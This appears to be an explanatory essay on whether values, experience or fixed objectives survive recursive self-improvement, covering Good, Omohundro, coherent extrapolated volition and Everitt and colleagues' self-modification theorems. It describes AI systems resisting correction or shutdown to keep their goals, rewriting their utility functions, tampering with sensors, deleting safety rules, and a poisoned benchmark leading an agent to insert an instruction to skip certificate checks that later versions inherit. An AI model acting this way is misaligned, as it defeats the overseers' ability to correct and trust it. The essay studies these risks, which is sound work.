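# Value preservation and the outcome of an intelligence explosion

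## What an intelligence explosion is, and what it could preserve

An intelligence explosion is a hypothesised rapid rise in machine capability, caused by AI systems that design more capable AI systems. Each system would be better than its maker at many kinds of mental work, including designing AI, so it could build a still better successor. This process is called recursive self-improvement, whether each step produces a new system or an improved version of the same one. Takeoff is the course and speed of the rise from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. All of this is conjecture, and many researchers reject the idea outright, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

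Much of the argument about an intelligence explosion concerns whether one could happen and how fast it would go. A separate question is what goals the machines at the end would have, and whether those goals would depend on the goals of the machines at the beginning.

### Good's argument and what it leaves open

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) sketched a route to such an explosion. Researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By spending many times more, they could match a human baby, and with a little more, the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that the date would be 1978.

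Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) gave the version of the argument that people still cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, an intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

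An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better at design than every human engineer, so anyone who accepts that one could exist has accepted that too. It doesn't follow that each round of design would bring as large a gain as the one before, and the argument doesn't establish what the later machines would be for. Good admitted that he could foresee little about the later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design them all: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition is about the first machine, and whether its successors would also be docile depends on what one machine passes on to the next.

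The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes an explosion as a series of generations of machines, each of which creates more intelligent machines. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Ord's subject is how fast the process could run, but his very broad use of "recursive self-improvement" is useful for other purposes. The term covers both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. It applies whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and it includes runs of improvement that quickly fizzle out.

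Other writers use a narrower definition. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with a definition that requires a system to increase its capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, likewise require that a system can revise the mechanisms that govern its later updates, though people may still approve the changes. The disagreement has practical effects. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recounts a working group in October 2026 that set out to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. The members soon found that they had to define the term more clearly, including whether it still applied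 if people had to do some of the steps, which already seems true of AI development today, or if people only supplied hardware and approved proposals.

Ord's inclusive use is more helpful for asking what survives, because an AI that rewrites itself and an AI that trains a replacement can each pass something on or fail to. A generation here means one round of improvement from a system to its successor, including a rewritten version of the same system.

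A machine might still care whether it rewrites itself or builds a replacement. Good remarked in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself by designing a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. But that only helps if the larger machine still cares about what the smaller one cared about, and Good gave no reason to expect that it would.

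*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that recursive improvement can also happen across a whole research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, rather than in a single machine. It can then be hard to say whose aims the next generation would inherit.

### Three things a generation might keep

An agent's values are the things it pursues for their own sake, whether or not anybody has written them down. Value preservation means that a successor has the same values as the system that made it, whether those values are good or bad. Suppose a baker cares that nobody on her street goes hungry, and she hands the shop to her son. Her values have survived if he gives away the unsold loaves because he cares about the same thing, but not if he does it for the tax deduction. In the second case, the neighbours may not find out until the tax rules change.

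Experience preservation means that a successor keeps its predecessor's capacity for conscious experience and the kinds of experience its predecessor had. If a blind man's guide dog retires and he gets another, the new dog also enjoys a walk and suffers from a thorn in its paw. If he switches to an electronic cane instead, he may get around just as well, but as far as anyone can tell the cane has no experiences.

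A fixed objective is a written goal or score that stays the same while everything else about the system may change. For example, a family might replace its coal boiler with a gas boiler and later with a heat pump, but leave the thermostat set to 20 degrees and judge each new system by how close it brings the house to that temperature.

These three need not be preserved together. Good considered the objection that nobody could properly motivate a machine because machines feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles already behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. If the first reply is right, a machine can pursue an aim without any experience at all. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) takes the same view of a far more powerful machine, which need not be sentient so long as it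 is very good at achieving its goals. So a line of machines could keep exactly the same values while losing experience at some point. A successor could also feel everything its predecessor felt but want something quite different, as children often want different things from their parents.

A score can also diverge from what it was meant to measure. A thermostat next to an oven can show the target temperature while the bedrooms are cold. Pu and colleagues describe this problem in self-improving AI, where the scores a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while its correctness, judged from outside, falls. If the system can also revise how it scores itself, a higher score may only mean that the test has changed, in which case the objective was never fixed. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) similarly argues that performance gains alone do not show that safety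 has been preserved.

People who want to steer an intelligence explosion by a fixed objective are also proposing to preserve something, namely the objective. It is the most strictly preserved part of the arrangement, since everything else may change to serve it. Any process of improvement needs some standard for "better", because without one there is no way to tell an improved version from one that is merely different.

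If a system pursues its written goal for its own sake, the goal is its value, and keeping the goal fixed is a form of value preservation. If the goal is only a test that others apply from outside, the system may pass it while wanting something else. So the dispute is at least as much about what to preserve as about whether to preserve anything. One side would preserve the written goal, and another would preserve whatever the agent actually wants. Someone who thinks an outcome is good only if there is somebody to enjoy it will want to know whether anyone would experience it before taking either side.

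### Good or bad values, kept or lost

Whether values survive improvement is a separate question from whether the surviving values are good, though writers often confuse the two. "Good" can mean here, roughly, that people would on reflection be glad to see a far more capable system pursue those values. This is close to what AI researchers call alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its designers, or people generally, want it to pursue. Value drift is an unintended change in values over one or more generations. Values can start out good or bad, and can then be preserved or drift, which gives four combinations.

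| Starting values | Successors keep them | The values drift |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Each generation pursues the same good ends with more ability. This is the best case, although a well-meaning system can still make mistakes. | The good start wears away. The outcome depends on how far the values move and whether anyone notices in time. |
| Bad | The bad ends persist, and each generation is better at reaching them. | The outcome is open. The values may improve, or they may become bad in a different way. |

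The bottom left cell shows why preserving values is not enough for a good outcome. A machine that faithfully copies its bad values into its successors has preserved them. One danger of recursive self-improvement, according to Ord, is that a single unaligned AI could get the chance to corrupt every AI that comes after it.

Researchers have already seen a small example of a self-improving system passing a flaw on to its later versions. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent can modify both a second agent, which does the tasks, and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters tampered with the benchmark that guided the changes. Some of its tasks used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary checks reject, and the modifying agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later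 versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had never met before, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. An instruction to skip a security check is hardly a value, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about what happens to an agent's aims. But it shows that later versions can inherit a flaw, and that more ordinary improvement may not remove it.

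The upper row looks more hopeful, but it depends heavily on the first system. Conitzer considers a plan in which people start the process with an AI on top whose job is alignment research, and then step back. He argues that, without further human involvement, this initial combined system is either successfully aligned with humanity or it is not. He allows one possible exception, in which the system faithfully simulates human beings and so in effect continues to consult them. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the initial system is aligned and whether that alignment lasts.

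Preserving values isn't strictly necessary for a good outcome, because values might drift for the better. Many people whose great-grandparents thought slavery acceptable find it abhorrent, and few would call that change a failure. But something has to make values better, and philosophers disagree about whether intelligence would. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, a summary of Chalmers's paper, presents this as a disagreement between Hume and Kant. On Hume's view, intelligence and values are independent, so a machine could become ever more intelligent while pursuing any aim. On Kant's view, morality follows from reason, so more rational machines should come to have better values. If Kant is right, strict preservation could do harm by holding later machines to the moral errors of earlier ones.

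Muehlhauser and Helm argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify. If so, probably only a small share of the values a machine could have would suit people. Without a Kantian pull toward good values, unguided drift would then usually lead to bad values, whether the machine started with good values or bad ones. Good starting values are therefore worth protecting, even though preserving them is not strictly necessary for a good outcome.

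People can also change a system's values on purpose, which differs from both preservation and drift. This calls for corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to let people correct it, change its goals or shut it down, which is close to what Good meant by docility. Corrigibility can conflict with value preservation, because a system that aims to keep its current values has a reason to resist correction. When nobody is sure that the starting values are good, passing on corrigibility may matter more than passing on those values.

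Correction also requires people who understand what they are correcting. Conitzer imagines an AI whose concepts humans can no longer follow, and compares asking for their feedback to asking a dog whether the household should move to Japan or Turkey. If an intelligence explosion went that far, later generations of AI would have to rely on whatever earlier ones had passed on.

The main question is whether the outcome of an intelligence explosion depends on what each generation of AI keeps: its values, its capacity for experience, or only its score on a fixed objective. Eight cases bear on this question. The first four are Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment about a superintelligence with one fixed objective; Steve Omohundro's claim that self-modifying agents would protect their goals, along with theorems that test it; the Gödel machine, which uses proofs to check each rewrite of itself,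 and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests; and Peter Salib's argument that an AI might decline to improve itself. The other four are the views of David Pearce, Chalmers and Nick Bostrom on preserving experience; experiments on language models that learn from their own output or from each other; Ord's model of the time between generations; and the practice of AI laboratories whose models help build the next model.

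## A superintelligence given one fixed objective: Muehlhauser and Helm's thought experiment

Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie of unlimited power that visits someone and announces that it will return in fifty years. The person must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the person has nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory that anyone tells it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie. In some stories from Jewish folklore, a golem follows its orders to the letter with results nobody wanted, such as a dish polished until it is as thin as paper.

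The genie is dangerous because it is powerful and literal. It can reach a goal by methods that no person would expect, and it follows the exact content of a rule without the common sense that people use to interpret each other's requests. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a superintelligence would also be powerful and literal. They regard common sense as a set of human psychological adaptations that a designed mind might lack.

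By stipulation, the genie never abandons or softens its rule, so its values are perfectly preserved. If the outcome is still bad, the rule must be the cause.

### Pleasure, suffering and desire

Suppose the rule is to maximise pleasure, as recommended by hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. The genie needs an exact definition of pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm take one from neuroscience, where on one emerging view pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. People get this gloss slowly and unreliably, through activities such as cooking a meal or falling in love, but a genie with enough neurosurgical skill could directly apply the maximum amount to everything they sense. It might be easier still to rebuild their brains so that they get the maximum from one experience that is easy to supply, such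 as lying motionless on the ground.

If pleasure is defined more broadly, as any reward signal in a brain or a computer, then human bodies are an inefficient way to produce it. The machine would do better to fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny digital minds, each running its reward signal up to the highest number it can. Each of these steps increases pleasure more efficiently but removes more of what people care about.

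A rule to minimise human suffering would have a worse result, even though it sounds more cautious. A machine could cure diseases and prevent wars, but as long as people existed, some suffering would remain, if only from minor injuries. Muehlhauser and Helm point out that if the machine killed everyone painlessly, human suffering would fall to zero and stay there.

A superintelligence told to satisfy people's desires could change what they want instead of leaving that choice to them. One person's desires often contradict each other, and satisfying one person can mean thwarting another. A machine that can rewrite desires could remove these conflicts by making everyone want only to lie quietly on the ground, and then everyone would have what they wanted. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Muehlhauser and Helm worked, has a similar example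 in which people are happiest when they sit quietly in jars. Chalmers also warns against an AI that fulfils human values by changing them.

Prohibitions do not work much better. If designers add a rule such as "never harm humans" on top of the machine's goals, the rule obstructs those goals. Muehlhauser and Helm expect that the machine would delete the code containing the rule or build new machines without it. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines could leave the rule out of the next. If the designers write the rule into the goals instead, the machine has no motive to remove it, but the designers have to define harm. MIRI points out that if harm means pain, a superintelligence could rewire people so that they feel none.

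The economist Robin Hanson has argued that whether AI systems obey the law matters more than whether they share human values. Chalmers replies that a system with far more power than humans and very different values would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

### What a short objective leaves out

These failures have a common cause. People care about many things, a short objective mentions only a few of them, and a machine that optimises hard enough will give up the rest. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pictures human values as a sum of hundreds of components, for example U1 to U245. Designers who give an AI ten commandments have at best passed on rough versions of the first ten, so the machine has no reason to protect the other 235.

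The machine will take resources away from things its objective omits if it can use them better elsewhere. Suppose the objective counts pleasure but not friendship, and the machine has a limited supply of energy. It will spend energy on friendship only if that energy wouldn't produce more pleasure some other way. A weak optimiser, such as a charity that tries to raise people's reported happiness, may never find a more efficient source of pleasure than friendship, so it does little harm with the same objective, but a superintelligence probably would find one.

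In the best-known example, from *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) imagines an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can ever affect. People's bodies, farms and cities contain matter that could become paperclips, and the AI's goal gives it no reason to spare them, even though it does not hate anyone. A respectable goal could have the same effect. Chalmers considers a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about whether humans exist, and concludes that humans could not expect to survive in the long run.

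In a 2009 essay, *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky denied that a longer list of values would solve the problem, or that even a nearly complete list would give a nearly ideal world. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

This conclusion does not follow if values add up. Suppose a machine maximises the sum of every component except one. The other components will total at least as much as they would in the best possible world, so the overall score falls short of that world's by no more than the loss in the missing component. If that component is one of 245 of similar size and cannot go far below zero, the outcome is only slightly worse than ideal. Boredom is different because it affects how much the other components are worth. Most people would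 say that the millionth replay of a wonderful evening adds little or nothing, however good the evening was. So Yudkowsky's claim is convincing for values that the others depend on, such as variety, freedom or contact with reality, and much weaker for a taste for cheesecake. But nobody has a reliable list of which values the others depend on.

Evidence suggests that people could not easily write such a list. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few of the men noticed the switch. The others readily gave reasons, such as liking the woman's smile when they had chosen a solemn face. If people can be this wrong about a choice they made moments earlier,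 they may also be wrong about what they want from the next million years.

Muehlhauser and Helm's case against particular moral theories is less secure. It relies on readers finding a universe of tiny blissful minds repugnant, and a committed hedonist could reply that such a universe would be excellent. They also admit they cannot show that every moral theory would fail, and they leave more than a dozen untested, including virtue theories and Kantian ethics. But they do show that if a powerful agent followed them literally, several simple and popular proposals would lead to worlds that almost nobody would choose.

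### Would a superintelligence see that its goal is foolish?

A person who had turned half the Earth into paperclips would surely question that goal, but a far more intelligent machine might still keep it. An agent needs some standard by which to judge a goal foolish. A paperclip maximiser can discover that a factory is in the wrong place, because the mistake leaves it with fewer paperclips. If it decides whether to keep making paperclips by working out which answer leads to more of them, it will keep making them. It could understand every human argument against its goal, and even predict which ones people would find most moving, without having any reason to act on them.

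Bostrom calls the general principle the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal or values. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He leaves open whether full rationality requires more, and gives the example of a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at planning, including at scheduling painful events for Tuesdays.

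Bostrom's thesis fits Hume's view that intelligence and values are independent. Chalmers suggests that if Kant was right instead that morality follows from reason, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". In that case, the Golem Genie would eventually recognize that its own rule was irrational. Later machines might likewise reject the values of earlier ones, which would make them harder to control but perhaps better.

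This hope requires Kant to be right about rationality, and the sort of rationality he had in mind to increase with intelligence. Chalmers notes that it might not, because Kant's notion of rationality may already have morality built into it. Chalmers leans more toward Hume, though he is not certain. He also cautions that the Humean picture, which separates goals from reasoning, is a possible design for an AI but not a necessary one.

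Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong. If there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might still be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them, or it might have some other desire strong enough to override them. To refute the thesis, one would have to show that nothing could be very good at achieving goals without also being moral. Showing that morality is rational isn't enough. The philosopher David Pearce comes close to making the stronger claim when he argues that full intelligence would bring benevolence.

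The orthogonality thesis establishes less than some people take from it. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to worries about AI, cites it against the idea that superintelligence would be benevolent because humans became less violent as they became more educated. The thesis does show that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, but it is about which minds are possible, not about which ones people are likely to build. *General purpose intelligence arguing the orthogonality thesis* goes further, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. This still leaves open which goals they would give it.

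Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing, have made it less obvious.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

A present-day language model can explain why somebody who asks to be happy doesn't want to spend eternity in a jar. It learned a good deal about the 245 components of human value from text, without anyone having to write them out. This seems to make the worry about a genie that takes wishes literally obsolete. Yampolskiy records an older form of the objection, that any system worth calling human-level must have common sense and so would not misunderstand what people want so badly.

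The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. A con artist may understand a widow's loneliness better than her children do and use that understanding to empty her bank account. The genie could know that the dish's owner wanted a clean dish and still polish it to nothing, because its goal is to follow the literal wording. Yampolskiy answers the objection by arguing that a system can be a very powerful optimiser and still not share human goals.

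This reply is right, but it still helps if a machine understands what people want. Muehlhauser and Helm thought that goals had to be explicit to be safe, so designers would face the apparently hopeless task of defining everything people care about. If a machine already has a good model of what people want, designers can try to make it act on that model instead of defining each part themselves. The hard part is then giving the machine that aim and checking that they have succeeded.

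Designers may give a superintelligence a slightly different aim than they intended. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Muehlhauser and Helm retell a well-known story, possibly apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The network passed the first tests but failed on new photographs. The pictures with tanks had been taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to detect shadows. Similarly, a language model trained to give answers that people approve of might acquire a concern for people or only for their approval, and the two could produce the same answers for a long time.

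Yampolskiy also reports a more optimistic argument from the critic Kruel. Kruel argues that AI systems are products, so each generation must be better at understanding and doing what people mean, or nobody will buy it. Yampolskiy answers that a product can be better than the last one without being good, as the state of most software shows. Commercial pressure does make a product that takes every request literally unlikely. But customers and testers can only reject behaviour they notice, so the pressure is weakest in situations nobody has tried yet, and a superintelligence would create many of those.

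### Preserving the way people change their minds

Suppose designers overcame all of this and built a superintelligence that wanted exactly what people want today. It might then hold humanity to today's values for ever, which writers on AI call value lock-in. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. They might have told it to arrange as many glorious deaths in battle as possible. People today would be glad that the Greeks never built one, and future generations might likewise be glad if today's values were never locked in.

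Letting a machine's values change freely would not solve this, since they could change for the worse. Yudkowsky proposed that the machine should instead work out and act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and still hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision was box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, was box B. Later in the essay, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If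 he became that person, his plan would horrify him, so his volition excludes the murder even though he sincerely intends it.

To extend this from Fred to everyone, the machine looks for points on which people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Arbital's example, the machine should prevent people from being turned into paperclips, because nearly everyone would still want to avoid that, but it should not intervene over pizza toppings, on which people might never agree.

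Muehlhauser and Helm favour this general approach because it leaves room for moral progress that a fixed list of values would prevent. Yudkowsky extended the worry about lock-in to his own procedure. He wanted it to be able to rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes called for that, and to shut down if they wanted no such machine. At first he included rules for compromise between people. He then argued that the starting procedure should leave such rules out if they made the procedure too hard to change, because getting rid of compromise is almost impossible if people have to compromise about how to do it.

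Critics have asked what happens if people's wishes still disagree after this reflection. Arbital answers that the machine should ignore areas of disagreement, and that if it finds no agreement anywhere, its designers have probably defined the procedure badly. This makes the proposal hard to refute, because any failure to agree can count as a fault in the definition. It is also risky, because, as the same page concedes, designers who tried a dozen definitions until one gave acceptable results would probably end up with the one whose remaining flaws were best hidden.

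It is also unclear whose wishes should count. The proposal counts every living human but leaves out animals and the dead, because living people can choose to take them into account. A reader commenting on the Arbital page objects that others would draw the line elsewhere, for example by counting everyone who has ever lived or giving more weight to those who already have influence, and that none of these choices is obviously the one everyone would settle on.

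Reflection might not make people kind, either. Arbital considers the possibility that 90 per cent of humanity would, even on reflection, accept a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. It suggests letting the project's contributors veto such a result. A veto might prevent that outcome, but it would also give the builders some of the control that the proposal was meant to keep from them.

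Even a small minority could be a problem, depending on how the machine settles disagreements. One scheme models a negotiation based on people's extrapolated wishes, and if the negotiation fails, a lottery makes one person dictator. In a 2023 note on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky accepted a criticism of this scheme by Thomas Cederborg. Suppose 1 per cent of people would like to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1 per cent chance of hell then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 100 = 1, equal to the value of heaven. The others would give up almost everything to avoid the lottery, so the 1 per cent could demand the whole future.

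Checking the result also poses a dilemma. If the Greeks had built such a machine and looked at its plans before letting it act, they might have been appalled by the lack of glorious deaths and overruled it. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming mistake could have turned their world into paperclips. Arbital now treats the whole idea as far too difficult for anyone's first advanced AI, which should carry out a limited task instead.

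The proposal tries to preserve a way of revising values. The first generation's choices may still bind later ones, because Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might settle into different stable results. The machine would also have to keep to its procedure while it rewrote the rest of itself. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered this part of the problem relatively straightforward in theory. Eight years later, Muehlhauser and Helm still listed as an open question how confident anyone could be that a machine would retain its values during self-improvement.

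## Would a self-modifying agent keep its goals? Omohundro's claim and the theorems that test it

A machine that can rewrite itself could also rewrite its goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that it would leave them alone. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", including one to protect their own goals. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

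### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible. If it makes its search algorithm faster, it will play better in every future game. But a subtle change to its goals would also affect everything it did afterwards, as he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper. So before it changes itself, the robot should work out how the changed version would behave, which it can judge only by its present goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro points out that the robot would resist being made to care about checkers too, because the new version would play less chess. The new version might be content with its mixture of games, but that doesn't count toward the present robot's goal.

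The argument also applies to an agent that builds a successor instead of modifying itself. A successor with different goals would usually serve the agent's present goals worse, so the agent has reason to give it the same goals, though it may not be sure of succeeding. Omohundro expected that even a system with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of theirs. Peter Salib uses a similar doubt to argue that an AI might decline to improve itself at all.

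Omohundro also thought that machines would want to make their goals explicit. Designers may leave an early system's goals implicit in its algorithm, but if later versions are going to rewrite the code, the system needs to make those goals clear to them. He expected it to use a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, and to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. An agent whose preferences fit no such function can waste its resources. If it prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, it may regard each leg of the circuit as an improvement and keep driving until it runs out of fuel.

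Writing down an agent's goals could change them. An AI that had absorbed its values from human writing might find them as hard to write down as people do. If its first written version left something out, later versions would leave it out too. A cautious agent might put off writing anything down to avoid this risk, but then its successors would have less to go by.

Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent could have a peculiar utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards it for storing a function whose value is always zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its function that it never expected to use. A more realistic exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves threats. An agent could give itself a real desire to take revenge on anyone who harms it, however much it loses by doing so, and then show its new function to its rivals. This would give them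 good reason to leave it alone, which would serve its original goals. Omohundro also describes systems that accept new goals to avoid something worse, such as a very poor system that agrees to promote a marketer's products for payment.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that bargaining, promises and blackmail, like threats, could give an agent reason to change its goals. They argue that this conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, since an agent's intelligence would influence how it changed its goals. That seems too strong, because Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not about which would last. But they are right that goals could change this way. In each case the agent decides by its present goals, as Omohundro says it should, and ends up with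 different ones. This is more likely to happen if many powerful AIs compete than if one has no serious rivals.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* makes a more basic objection. An agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to that goal, because it no longer has it. Someone who stops wanting to learn the violin is not irrational to sell their violin. If this is right, rationality alone does not require an agent to keep its goals.

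The objection seems right about goals that fade. But an agent deciding whether to rewrite its goal still has the old one. If it always takes the action that it expects to serve its current goal best, it will reject the rewrite as it would any other action that led to less chess. So the objection doesn't refute Omohundro's conclusion for agents that choose this way. The remaining question is exactly how an agent must choose for the conclusion to hold.

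### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) answered that question mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent acts and the environment then returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The agent has beliefs about how likely each percept is and a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on the history so far. Its utility function scores each step between 0 and 1, depending on the history up to that point.

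Later scores count for less. The agent multiplies the next step's score by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the score after that by γ², and so on. If every step scores 1, the total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest total any agent can reach. With γ = 0.9, for example, the maximum is 10.

With each action, the agent does something in the world and also chooses the policy, or the utility function, that it will have at the next step. Everitt and colleagues let it make practically any change at any time. This overestimates what a real machine could do, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for one with fewer options.

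An agent that plans ahead under these conditions has to choose which utility function to use for scoring future events and predict which policy it will be following by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that do this differently. In the table, u₁ is the agent's present utility function, u₂ is its utility function after the first step, h₁ is the history after one step, and E is the expected value.

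| Agent | What it maximises | Whose future choices it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …] | Those of its present policy |
| Ignorant | E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] | Those of its present policy |
| Realistic | E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …] | Those of the policies it will actually have by then |

A hypothetical robot's utility function returns 0.6 for each step it spends cleaning floors. The robot discovers that it can rewrite the function to return 1 for each step it does nothing. It looks ten steps ahead and does not discount future utility.

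If the robot is hedonistic, it scores each future step with the function it will have by then. Cleaning is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, while rewriting the function and doing nothing is worth 10 × 1 = 10, so it rewrites. If it is realistic, it foresees that the rewritten robot would stop cleaning, and it scores the dirty floors with its present function. Rewriting is then worth 0 and cleaning is worth 6, so it keeps the function. If it is ignorant, it assumes that it will keep cleaning even if it modifies itself. It expects 6 either way and might rewrite the function by accident.

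Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result, with Theorem 14 covering hedonistic agents. No step can score more than 1, so no plan is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A hedonistic agent reaches that maximum by installing a function that gives 1 to everything, so this rewrite is always among its best options. Afterwards, it might be indifferent to being switched off. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, and could be hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a reward, could build hedonistic agents if they forget about self-modification.

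Theorem 15 is about ignorant agents, which calculate the value of a plan as if their present policy would carry on. If two plans involve the same behaviour in the world but install different policies for later, an ignorant agent values them equally and has no reason to prefer the harmless one. A Mars rover of this kind might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, because it expects to think equally well afterwards.

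Theorem 16 supports Omohundro's claim. If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later installs will also choose the best actions, as judged by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a new policy that would act worse, by the original function, after at least one percept it might receive. The agent could take the same action in the world but keep its present policy, which would do better after that percept and at least as well after every other. The new policy is therefore worth less, and the agent won't install it. Any policy it does install must be as good as the original, so the same reasoning applies at every later step.

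Bill Hibbard had already shown that an agent of this kind has at least one best policy that never modifies itself, but his result left open whether other, equally good policies do. Everitt and colleagues show that all of the best policies are safe in this sense, even when the agent breaks ties at random.

Greater intelligence does not make an agent realistic. A hedonistic robot that got better at planning would only find the rewrite sooner. Omohundro's drive therefore depends on how an agent values the future, and the designers or the training process have to get that right before the agent learns to modify itself.

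The theorem also applies to the agent's behaviour rather than the text of its utility function. A realistic agent may replace the function, perhaps to run faster, as long as the new version of the agent would act just as well by the old standard in the situations it will actually meet. This freedom suits an intelligence explosion, in which later generations might share no code with earlier ones. But it also means that people could not check whether values had survived by comparing the written functions.

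The theorem does not cover everything that can go wrong, either. If the cleaning robot's function scores the readings of a dirt sensor, the robot might leave the function alone and put tape over the sensor. Everitt and colleagues say that their result does not rule out this sort of tampering. Omohundro advised defining the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, so that a clean reading from a taped sensor would not count toward it. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. A real machine would need some way to find out, such as the proofs that a Gödel machine requires.

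### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues assumed an agent that always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent's choices are only close to the best. It defines an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices give it an expected utility within ε of the best it could achieve.

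Suppose that γ is 0.9, so the most an agent can get is 10, and that ε is 0.1, or 1 per cent of that maximum. The agent could install a series of policies that clean perfectly for 44 steps and then do nothing for ever. From the 45th step, it loses everything it could still have achieved, which is worth 10 at that step. Discounted back to the first step, this loss is 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error.

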